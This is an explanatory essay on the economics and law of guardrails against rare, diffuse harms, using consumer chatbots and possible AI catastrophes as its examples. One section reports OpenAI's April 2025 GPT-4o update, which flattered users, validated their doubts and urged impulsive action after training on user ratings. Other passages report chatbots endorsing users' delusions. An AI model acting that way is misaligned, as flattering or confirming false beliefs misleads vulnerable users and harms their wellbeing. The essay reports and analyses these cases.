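# Why companies can under-invest in guardrails against rare, widely spread harms, and how liability and regulation respond

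## Rare, widely spread harms and the legal tools against them

The economic analysis of accident law studies how legal rules change the care that people and companies take to avoid hurting others. It has long been concerned with companies whose products seriously harm a very small share of users. The company pays for prevention, but most of the harm falls on others. If the company pays for only part of that harm, a guardrail (any feature, training, limit or procedure meant to stop a product from causing harm) can benefit society by well more than it costs and still lose the company money.

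Economists developed most of this theory with drivers, factories and polluters in mind. Lawmakers and courts now have to apply it to consumer chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed messages in ordinary language. Most people use chatbots for everyday tasks such as homework or coding, but in a survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had used one for emotional support or advice.

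### How many chatbot users are in distress

The best-known numbers come from OpenAI's own *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated the percentage of users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The post didn't give the total number of users needed to convert these percentages into numbers of people, but Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported them alongside a user base of more than 800 million a week. By February 2026, the base had grown to more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

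| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign, so adding them would overstate the total. The last column is based on the assumption that the shares stayed the same while the user base grew and OpenAI changed its models. The February update gave a new user count but no new shares, and researchers have kept using the old ones. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) still used the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning in November 2026.

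These numbers are also uncertain because very rare things are hard to measure, even with a good instrument. OpenAI compared the task to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and the test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, testing 10,000 people will flag about 100 healthy people along with the one who is ill. Software that scans conversations for signs of psychosis has the same problem, and a small change in how strictly it flags conversations can change the estimate a lot. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

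Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, has published different kinds of figures. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. In 0.076% of conversations, there was severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude did something like confirm a delusional belief or supply made-up information. The paper calculates that, at those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have roughly 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user and 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

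These are counts of conversations, so a person who returned forty times in the week could appear forty times, and the figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's percentages. Their advantage is that the 0.076% describes something the chatbot did, whereas OpenAI's percentages describe the state of the user. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true rate is higher, since people who act on bad guidance often don't come back to report it. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation, which suggests that a company watching only its approval ratings could miss the problem.

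### From distress to harm

The percentages in the table don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this point, but it is right that mental health symptoms exist in every human society and that a large enough user base will include people who have them.

To estimate whether, and how much, ChatGPT harmed people in distress, one would need to know how often it answered them badly and what would have happened to them with a better answer or no chatbot at all. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of responses falling short of its own standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. But the company didn't give the rate that remained, and a 65% cut from one bad answer in five would leave far more bad answers than the same cut from one in five thousand. OpenAI also reported that the updated model met its standards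 in 91% of cases on a test of difficult suicide conversations, up from 77% for the earlier version. Because OpenAI built that test out of hard cases, the remaining 9% doesn't show how often the model answers badly in ordinary use.

The figures don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Three people might each type the same sentence about wanting to die, and all three would count equally towards the 0.15%. Yet one feels calmer after the conversation and calls a friend, another would have come through the night either way, and the third gets worse after the chatbot agrees that nobody would miss them.

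Some researchers have instead studied reported cases of harm. Of the 185 first-hand and second-hand accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 102 involved delusions, and in about half of those the chatbot had endorsed the false belief. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from 19 users whose conversations had gone badly wrong. Around half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as schemes for travelling faster than light. This evidence makes it hard to believe that chatbots never contribute to harm. It can't be used to estimate how common the harm is, because the studies selected cases where harm was reported, and nobody knows how many similar users were unharmed.

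The benefits also have to be weighed. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and their most common reason for using a chatbot was not wanting to burden other people. Benefits were spread broadly across the group, but those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on the chatbot and more chatbot behaviour that made harm easier. The same product may therefore help most of its distressed users while endangering a few, who are probably the least able to protect themselves.

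It is still unknown how many people chatbots have left worse off than they would otherwise have been, and this is the number that matters most for law and economics. It could be a small or a large share of the 1.2 million. Even a small share would matter, because if ChatGPT made things worse for one in a thousand of them, that would be 1,200 people.

### Three different things called a rare harm

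Arguments about rare harms often go wrong because people have different things in mind. A useful measure is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million injury, the expected harm is $1 per user, or $1 billion across a billion users. The following three cases use numbers invented so that each has an expected harm of $1 billion a year.

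A harm that is rare for each user can still be frequent in total. For example, a product with a billion users might seriously injure one in a million of them every year, at a cost of $1 million per injury. Each user would have little reason to worry, but the company would face about 1,000 injuries a year, enough to look for patterns and measure whether a new guardrail reduces the number. The harm is easy to overlook because the victims live in different places and do not know one another, and each injury looks like an isolated misfortune.

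**Some harms are hard to trace.** Suppose the same 1,000 injuries are of a type that 50,000 other people would have suffered anyway, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. For any one of the 51,000 victims, the chance that the product caused the injury is about 2%. Pollution is the classic example. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) uses it to explain the legal principle of causation, under which a firm that pollutes an area must pay for the cancers it caused but not for those with other causes. The principle is sensible, but it means a firm can do damage that is visible in a region's statistics while no individual patient can show that the firm caused their cancer.

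**A single catastrophe.** Suppose an event costing $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year. Most likely, decades will pass without it, with no injuries to count and no trend to watch. During that time, a company with no guardrail will have the same clean record as a careful one. If the event does happen, it will cost more than almost any company could pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to cover the harm it may cause, and Shavell notes that such a party has too little reason to be careful.

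AI companies already face possible catastrophes of this sort. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes risks that already cause documented harm from less certain ones that could be severe, such as AI help with biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help with such weapons.

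The chatbot harms described above belong mostly to the first two groups, though they don't fit neatly into either. The rest of this discussion calls those two groups diffuse harm, meaning harm spread over so many people, places or causes that no one victim or event shows its size. Harm from a chatbot is in one respect easier to trace than harm from chimney smoke, because the conversation often survives and a family or a court can read exactly what the program wrote. But even a complete transcript cannot show whether someone who was already ill would have lived if the program had written something else.

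### Paying after harm, or requiring safeguards before it

After a dangerous product hurts someone, a court can order the company to pay for the loss. The duty to pay is called liability, and the money is called damages. A legislature or regulator can also require safeguards in advance, through a rule called a mandate.

Shavell defines two basic forms of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care.

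Suppose a chatbot causes 80 serious injuries a year, each costing the victim $1 million, and a guardrail costing $10 million a year would prevent 50 of them. If the company leaves the guardrail out, it will probably have to pay under negligence as well as strict liability, because a court is likely to find that reasonable care included a $10 million safeguard that prevents $50 million in harm. If the company puts the guardrail in, 30 injuries remain. The company pays $30 million for them under strict liability but nothing under negligence, which leaves the victims to bear their own losses.

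Negligence is also harder for courts to apply than strict liability. Under both rules, a court must establish the harm and its cause, but under negligence it must also determine how careful the company was and how careful it should have been, which is difficult while engineers still disagree about which guardrails work. Negligence is nonetheless the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as using explosives. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thought American courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

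Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. A defect can be a flaw in the design or a missing warning. Shavell points out that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous one, which would give the company enough reason to make it safe without any lawsuits. Few chatbot users can know the risks that well, since even the company's own estimates of distress are rough. People who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have already sued OpenAI, and a later section covers the limits of such suits.

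A mandate can be enforced before anyone is hurt. If a law requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, a regulator can fine a company as soon as it releases a chatbot without that feature. Other mandates might require testing before release or a system for alerting someone. OpenAI already offers an alert system voluntarily. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if it detects a possible risk. A legislature could require every chatbot maker to offer such a feature, or go further and require it to be on by default.

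Although liability applies only after harm occurs, it can also help prevent harm, because companies that foresee having to pay damages may add guardrails beforehand. This is the main economic reason for having liability. Liability and regulation differ more in who needs to know what than in when they act. Liability, Shavell argues, uses what victims know about how they were hurt, while regulation may do better where the state has to work to discover that harm has happened. Regulation can also restrain a company too poor to pay damages. Liability has the advantage that its administrative costs arise only once somebody has been hurt, whereas a regulator usually has to keep checking companies that may never hurt anyone.

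Timing is harder still when the technology changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for firm proof may leave people exposed. People who accept all the facts above still disagree about what to do, and fall roughly into three camps. Some would make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own guardrails, arguing that a company knows its own product best. Others would require safeguards in advance, because they expect many victims never to sue and some harms to be too large for anyone to repay. A third group would hold back from both, fearing that companies under legal threat will refuse or cut short conversations that help far more people than they hurt, and that lawmakers will require guardrails before anyone knows whether they work.

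## Why companies may spend too little on preventing rare harms

A company deciding how careful to be has to weigh the cost of care against the cost of accidents. The standard model in the economics of accidents puts both into one formula. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the size of the harm if the accident happens. More spending makes the accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of care for society is the x that makes this total as small as possible:

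x + p(x)h

At that point, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that spends less skips precautions worth more than they cost, while spending beyond that point prevents less than a dollar of expected harm for each extra dollar.

The company, however, looks at its own costs, and these may include only part of the harm. Let q be the share of harm borne, meaning the fraction of the harm it causes that the company ends up paying for, through damages, fines or lost business. The company then chooses the x that minimises

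x + q p(x)h

If q is 1, the two formulas are identical, and a company that thinks only of profit will take as much care as society would want. Shavell traces the first proof of this result to a 1973 article by Brown. If q is below 1, the company stops spending when the next dollar would prevent 1/q dollars of harm. If q is 5%, it stops when another dollar would still prevent $20 of harm.

Rarity alone doesn't cause under-investment in either formula. Whether the probability of harm is one in ten or one in ten million, a company that paid for the harm in full would take the right amount of care. In this model, it would also be right to leave some rare harms unprevented, because preventing them would cost more than the harm. So a maker hasn't necessarily spent too little just because its product sometimes injures people and it could have prevented some of the injuries. The argument for under-investment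 also requires q to be well below 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, the weekly figure that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported for ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. The other numbers in this example are illustrative. The chatbot causes 100 severe harms a year, each as bad as losing $10 million, so the total is $1 billion a year, or $2 per user. A guardrail would prevent 50 of these harms and cost $200 million a year. A small part of that cost is for engineers and computing. Most of it is lost business, because the guardrail would interrupt many harmless conversations and some of those users would leave or stop paying.

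A guardrail that costs $200 million and prevents $500 million in harm would leave society $300 million better off. A company that bears 5% of the harm would save only $25 million, so installing the guardrail would leave it $175 million worse off.

| Share of harm borne | What the guardrail saves the company | Company's net result after the $200 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | loses $175 million |
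| 20% | $100 million | loses $100 million |
| 40% | $200 million | breaks even |
| 100% | $500 million | gains $300 million |

The company would install the guardrail only if it bore more than 40% of the harm. Below that share, it may leave the guardrail out even if everyone at the company cares about the victims, because a manager who compares the products' accounts with and without it will see that it loses money.

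The result depends heavily on how lost use is counted. The $200 million is the company's loss, and society's loss could be smaller or larger. If the users who leave switch to a rival chatbot, their money moves with them and society loses much less than $200 million, although some of the 50 harms may move to the rival too. If they instead go without help they valued, they bear a loss that the company's accounts don't include. If that loss is $350 million on top of the company's own, the guardrail would cost $550 million to prevent $500 million of harm, and society would be better off without it. A company that ignores much of the harm to its users may also ignore some of the benefit to them, so a low q doesn't prove that every guardrail a company leaves out is worth having.

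The 40% threshold also assumes that the company pays the same share of whatever harm remains, as it would under strict liability. Under negligence, a company that installs a reasonable guardrail pays nothing for the 50 harms that still occur. Installing it would therefore save a company with a 5% share $50 million instead of $25 million, and the threshold would fall to 20%. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a negligent defendant can often avoid paying for accidents that would have happened even with proper care. If the company can do that, it faces claims only for the 50 harms the guardrail would have prevented, and the threshold returns to 40%. More generally, they prove that negligence with this exemption gives the same incentive as strict liability to a defendant who escapes liability a fixed part of the time.

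### Why companies bear only part of the harm

**Many victims never sue.** Shavell gives an example in which an accident is certain to cause $100 of harm unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts the probability to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, twice what they could recover, so no victim sues, the injurer doesn't spend the dollar, and society loses $100. If the injurer knew that victims would sue anyway, it would spend the dollar, and the expected total cost, including lawsuits, would be $4. Victims have no reason to consider this saving, because their own accident has already happened when they decide whether to sue. Shavell adds that there can also be too many lawsuits, and suspects that many suits over car accidents cost a lot and do little to make people drive more safely.

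When the harm is a death valued at $10 million, as in the example above, the cost of suing is a smaller obstacle, but others remain. A family may never open the chat logs or may not want to spend years arguing about them, and a lawyer may doubt that anyone can prove what caused the death. If only one victim in 20 recovers damages, the company's expected payment is 5% of the harm. In principle, courts could correct this by multiplying the damages by 1/q, which is 20 here.

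**Some victims are not customers.** A product that hurts its buyers may lose sales, but buyers have much less reason to leave when it hurts somebody else. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the examples of fishermen who suffer from an oil spill and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. Neither group was buying from the company, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

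The legal scholar Noam Kolt applied this reasoning to AI in a 2024 law review article about large and hard-to-predict societal harms. His main example is an AI coding tool that sometimes writes code with security holes. Programmers who use the tool suffer a little because their software is worse, but most of the harm falls on the people who use that software, who may never have heard of the tool. Kolt compares their losses to the damage from carbon emissions, which also falls mostly on people who had no part in the sale.

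Several features of the example further reduce the company's share. The harm reaches its victims through a programmer who could have checked the code, so the victims may struggle to hold the toolmaker responsible. Each may lose too little to justify organising a claim with thousands of strangers. And a serious flaw in very widely used software could do more damage than any one company or insurer could pay for. Kolt also doubts that programmers will demand safer tools, since many can't judge how secure the generated code is, and those who can may know that toolmakers don't yet have a safer version to sell.

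Kolt concludes that AI developers bear "only a fraction" of the costs of the harms they may cause, but doesn't estimate the fraction, which probably varies a lot. A bank that buys a coding tool has its own customers and regulators, so if the tool lets in a thief, the bank will have both a reason to complain and the means to do it. The slow spread of machine-written misinformation has no victim with a similar reason and means to complain, so the developer's share of those costs could be close to zero.

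**Customers may misjudge small risks.** In the worked example, the guardrail prevents $1 of harm per user each year and costs 40 cents per user. Well-informed users would pay for it, so a company that offered it would win business. But if customers know only how dangerous chatbots are on average and can't tell which companies are careful, no company can charge more for being careful. In Shavell's model, companies in this situation take no care at all without liability, even though customers are right about the average risk.

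If customers also underestimate the average risk, they use the product more than they would if they knew the truth. A user who thinks the risk is a tenth of its real size will value the guardrail at 10 cents, which is less than it costs. This mistake is easy to make because the true risk in the example is one in five million a year, and few people have a feel for how that differs from one in 50 million. With chatbots, unlike water heaters or power tools, the users in most danger can also be the least likely to leave, because a person who is becoming delusional may grow more attached to a chatbot that agrees with the delusion.

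**The harm may exceed the company's assets.** Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers an injurer who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. A liability of $100,000 is no worse for this person than one of $30,000, because either would take everything they own. The same applies to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant where an accident could cost billions. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build the plant when it should have built something else.

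Insurance doesn't automatically solve this. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. Many people in that position will sensibly choose not to buy it, which is one argument for making such insurance compulsory. Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because taking proper care removes the liability altogether. Care can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who couldn't pay the full loss.

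If a company with $50 billion in assets caused the $1 trillion catastrophe described earlier, it could lose at most 5% of the harm. The catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year. A safeguard that halves that probability, for example by making a model refuse to help with a weapon, would save society $500 million a year in expected harm and save the company $25 million, as in the chatbot example.

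A different safeguard might leave the probability of an accident unchanged but halve the damage, perhaps by letting engineers shut down a misused model within minutes. Society would again save $500 million a year, but the company would save nothing, because an accident costing $500 billion would bankrupt it just as one costing $1 trillion would. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out more generally that a company paying a fixed fraction of every loss still has some reason to make losses smaller, while one whose payments are capped by its assets has none unless it can reduce the loss enough to survive it. In their model, the second kind of company therefore takes either the right amount of care or none.

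In theory, a company that may go bankrupt could also spend too much on care, because some of that money would otherwise have gone to its victims. Shavell notes in his survey that this won't happen when the probability of an accident is low, which rules it out for the catastrophes in question. Limited assets matter less for the more ordinary harms from chatbots. A very large company could pay $1 billion a year if courts ordered it to, though a small start-up with a popular companion app might not be able to pay damages for even one death.

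### Why rarity makes the problem worse

In practice, the company has to find out how many harms the guardrail would prevent, and the rarer the harm, the harder this is. This section has so far assumed that the company knows the exact number.

Technology companies usually test a change with an A/B test, which compares a group of users who get the new version with a group who keep the old one. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of a severe harm from 1 to 2 per 100,000 users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the conventional 5% significance threshold, the company needs about 2.4 million users in each group. Even then, it would be comparing roughly 24 harms with 47. With much smaller groups, it might see three harms against five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

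The harms in the worked example are rarer still, at one per five million users a year. To check in the same way that the guardrail halves them, the company would need about 235 million users in each group for a year. Together, the two groups would make up nearly its entire user base, and one group would have to go without the guardrail while the company waited for enough people to be harmed. The company would also need a reliable way to learn of every harm, including the suicide of someone who just stopped logging in.

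A loss of users caused by the guardrail is much easier to detect. If the guardrail reduced the share of users who come back the next day from 50% to 49%, an A/B test with about 39,000 users in each group would have the same 80% chance of detecting the drop. The company can therefore learn within days how many users a guardrail drives away, but may never learn how many people it saved. Asking for evidence before approving a feature is normally good practice, but here a manager who does so will tend to get evidence of the lost users and not of the harm prevented.

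Companies can partly avoid this problem by measuring something more common than the harm itself, such as how often a model gives dangerous answers in test conversations. OpenAI published figures of this kind for GPT-5. A few thousand test conversations can show clearly that dangerous answers have become less frequent, but not how many injuries the change prevented.

Rarity also makes a guardrail more expensive to run, because a detector for a rare problem, like a test for a rare disease, raises many false alarms for each real case it finds. Suppose a detector for users who may be planning suicide correctly flags 95% of them and correctly ignores 95% of everyone else. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users are affected in a given week, which is 150 out of every 100,000. The detector would flag about 143 of those 150, along with about 4,990 other users, or about 35 false alarms for every correct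 one.

Among 500 million users, the detector would wrongly flag about 25 million. If each of them used the chatbot a little less in response, and this cost the company $8 per person a year, the company would lose $200 million, the same amount as the guardrail costs in the worked example. Even a detector that made no mistakes would flag 750,000 of these users, or at least 7,500 for each of the 100 severe harms.

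The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds to it. Showing a crisis line number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a company can tolerate many false alarms. Ending the conversation or contacting a relative by mistake can do more. A detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, instead of one in 20, would produce fewer false alarms than true ones. But a company that bears 5% of the harm has little reason to pay for building one.

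### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A company can run many tests and still release a product with a serious problem, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made its answers noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing the user. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

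Part of the cause was how OpenAI had trained the model. Companies improve chatbots by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to produce more high-scoring ones. In this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

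OpenAI had then put the model through its usual checks before releasing it:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests that could inform the release tracked sycophancy, although researchers at the company had been discussing the risk for some time.
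- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off.

OpenAI released the update despite its testers' unease because the test results were good and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

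OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and users tend to like sycophantic models. A larger test would not have solved this, because the flattery was already common and the flaw was in the measure. The approval ratings that Sharma and colleagues later studied for Claude had the same weakness. The episode also fits the imbalance of evidence described above, since OpenAI had numbers showing that users were happy and only a few people's impressions as evidence against the model.

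One can also read the episode as a success for market pressure, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days and without a court order. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results looked good. But the problem was unusually easy to notice because huge numbers of people could see the flattery. If the update had left most conversations unchanged and endangered only a few people with delusions, two days of monitoring would probably not have revealed the danger.

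OpenAI wrote this account itself and did not report how many people the update harmed, if any. Nothing in the account suggests that the company skipped a safeguard to save money. It is better evidence that rare or unfamiliar harms are hard to detect than that companies detect them and decide not to pay to prevent them.

### Whether reputation and competition close the gap

Lost business counts towards the share of harm a company bears, so the company could have good reasons to be careful even if nobody ever sued it. Polinsky and Shavell think these reasons are often strong, because problems with a widely sold product tend to attract attention from customers and regulators. They report that liability had not measurably improved the safety of any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. Few products are as widely sold as ChatGPT, and journalists follow AI companies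 closely, so on this view chatbots should be among the products that need liability least.

The worked example shows roughly how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose damages and fines alone make the company bear 5% of the harm, or $500,000 for each severe case. To reach 40%, it would have to lose another $3.5 million in business per case. If each user brings in $20 of profit a year, 175,000 users would have to leave for a year after each case, or 17.5 million for all 100 cases. That is 3.5% of the user base, which is plausible for a company that gets very bad press that year.

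But the loss of reputation encourages prevention only if it also shrinks when the company makes its product safer. The guardrail prevents 50 harms and leaves 50, and 50 deaths are still enough to draw heavy press coverage. If the public reacts to the worst story of the year and not to the number of victims, the company may lose about as many users with the guardrail as without it. It would then have a strong reason to avoid bad publicity and a much weaker one to halve the harm. Reputation could also make the company spend more on prevention than the harm justifies, because q can rise above 1 if the public blames a chatbot for deaths it had nothing to do with.

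Polinsky and Shavell's argument also depends partly on regulation. Their main examples of widely sold products are drugs and cars, which must meet safety rules regardless of what customers notice. Consumer chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people before they had any comparable regulator. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when a product harms people who are not customers, because the market does not penalise the company for that harm.

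Competition could increase or reduce investment in safety. Kolt expects it to reduce investment, because AI companies are under heavy pressure to release the most capable system first. Time and money spent on safety can't be used to build that system faster, and a safeguard that makes the product less impressive may drive customers away. Kolt describes how Google and Meta scrambled to catch up after the release of ChatGPT, and quotes a warning by Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind that companies in a race may "cut corners". A careful company could fall behind and lose the market to companies that take more risks. This account of the incentives is plausible, but Kolt doesn't measure how much the race reduced spending on safety.

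Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model of a supply chain and reaches a more favourable result for one part of the industry. In the model, one provider builds a large language model, and several competing firms pay to use it in their own products. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers a fine or a loss of reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The provider decides first, and its training helps every agency, whereas an agency's own training helps only that agency.

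Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the downstream firms spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a cost saving that adds $1 to the industry's total profit gains the firm about $2.33, of which $1.33 comes from its rivals.

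Companies can spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profits and still spend too little. Tsoy also calculates the spending that would maximize market welfare, which is the industry's profits plus customers' gains from the products. With the same five firms, downstream spending falls slightly short of that level, and only tougher competition would push it above. Tougher competition can also reduce total safety spending, because it leaves firms with less profit to gain from investing. Market welfare in the main model leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that it doesn't always raise the best level of spending, because safer products are cheaper and so get used more, and some accidents will happen however much training the model gets.

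The provider is more likely to spend too little, because its safety training benefits every downstream firm but it receives only part of that value through the fees it negotiates with each one. The firms could all be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each bargains separately and has no reason to pay for a benefit to its rivals. Moving some of the firms' existing liability to the provider wouldn't help in this model, because the provider would raise its fees to cover it. Adding new liability could raise the provider's spending, provided that training can prevent most of the accidents.

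This analysis doesn't fully fit ChatGPT, because OpenAI both builds the model and sells the chatbot to the public. It applies better to a small company that builds a companion app on somebody else's model. Even then, competition can strengthen the company's response only to harm it already pays for. Under Tsoy's formulas, downstream firms have no reason to pay for safety if accidents cost them nothing, however fierce the competition. Competition doesn't make a company pay for harm to strangers or for injuries that customers never hear about.

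Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors that become predictably less frequent as companies add safety training, and its firms can always pay their losses in full. Its results therefore don't apply to the company with $50 billion in assets and a trillion-dollar risk, which would gain nothing from a safeguard that cut the damage in half.

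## The case for making companies pay after harm

If a company spends too little on guardrails because it bears only 5% of the harm, the most direct fix is to make it bear more. Supporters of liability want courts to bring that share as close to 100% as they can and let the company choose its own guardrails. In the worked example, a company that paid for every severe harm would install the $200 million guardrail, and it would also have a reason to look for a better one. If its engineers could prevent the same 50 harms for $20 million, perhaps with a detector that raises fewer false alarms, the company would save $180 million. A regulator who had already required the $200 million guardrail might never learn about the alternative.

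The argument depends on the company knowing its product better than anyone else. The company has the conversation logs, the test results and the engineers who built the model. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil agrees with AI companies that regulators are badly placed to write detailed safety rules for them. He concludes that the companies should pay for any harm they cause, even if they followed the best practices of the day.

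In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel applies Shavell's four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. Three favour liability for ChatGPT: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay, and which system costs less to run. Sarel finds that the fourth, whether injurers escape lawsuits, favours regulation unless someone designs a form of liability that makes the threat of a lawsuit credible.

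The idea also has support in the US government. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks expect existing liability law to work better than new rules. But few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful its developer had to be.

### Negligence and strict liability compared

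Negligence and strict liability can produce the same amount of care. Sarel gives the example of a developer who could spend another hour reviewing code before release, which would reduce the chance of a $20,000 mistake by one percentage point. The review would save $200 on average, so the developer should do it if the hour costs less than that. Under strict liability, the developer makes this comparison itself because it will pay the $20,000 if the mistake happens. Under negligence, a court makes the comparison afterwards. If the court treats a developer as careless whenever it skipped a review costing less than $200, the developer will do the review in the same cases.

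This works only if the court correctly calculates how much care to require. If it requires too little, developers will take too little care. If its standard is hard to predict, they may take too much, overspending to make sure they look careful. Courts also rely heavily on industry standards, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). A company that matches its rivals therefore has some protection from liability even if all of them are doing too little, and it has little reason to invent a guardrail that nobody else uses.

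The two rules differ more in how widely a company would deploy its product. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company could offer a companion version of its chatbot to 10 million more people. It would earn $30 million a year, and users would get $10 million of benefit beyond what they paid. Even with every reasonable guardrail, the product would cause five severe harms totaling $50 million, so society would be $10 million worse off. Under negligence, the company would owe nothing for those harms because it took reasonable care, so it would launch the product and keep the $30 million. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harms and would lose $20 million, so it would not launch.

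Weil makes the same point with a car accident. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow with AI and not ask whether the company should have released the model at all.

Strict liability can also keep a useful product off the market. If the users' extra benefit were $30 million instead of $10 million, society would gain $10 million from the launch, but the company would still lose $20 million at its current price. It could avoid that loss by charging each user about $2 more a year, and Weil expects customers to share the cost of liability in this way. That works when the people who benefit are the ones who pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI may also bring large benefits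 to people other than its users, and strict liability charges a company for harming strangers without crediting it for helping them.

Strict liability does little for people whose illness might have had another cause, but it spares plaintiffs from having to show what the company should have done differently. Most of the evidence for that is inside the company, in records of how it trained the model and which safeguards it rejected. American plaintiffs can demand documents once a suit is under way, but finding and interpreting them is expensive. The model may also have changed by then, making it hard to reconstruct the version that gave the harmful answer. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, goes too far in calling this burden of proof impossible.

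Negligence liability can discourage a company from finding out how dangerous its product is. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, a company may avoid investigating or recording a risk because the record could later help a plaintiff prove carelessness. For example, a manager may decide not to commission a study of suicidal users because a lawyer could read its findings to a jury. Strict liability weakens this motive, since the company pays whether or not it knew of the risk, but doesn't remove it, because the study might still help a plaintiff prove causation.

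### How far liability should go

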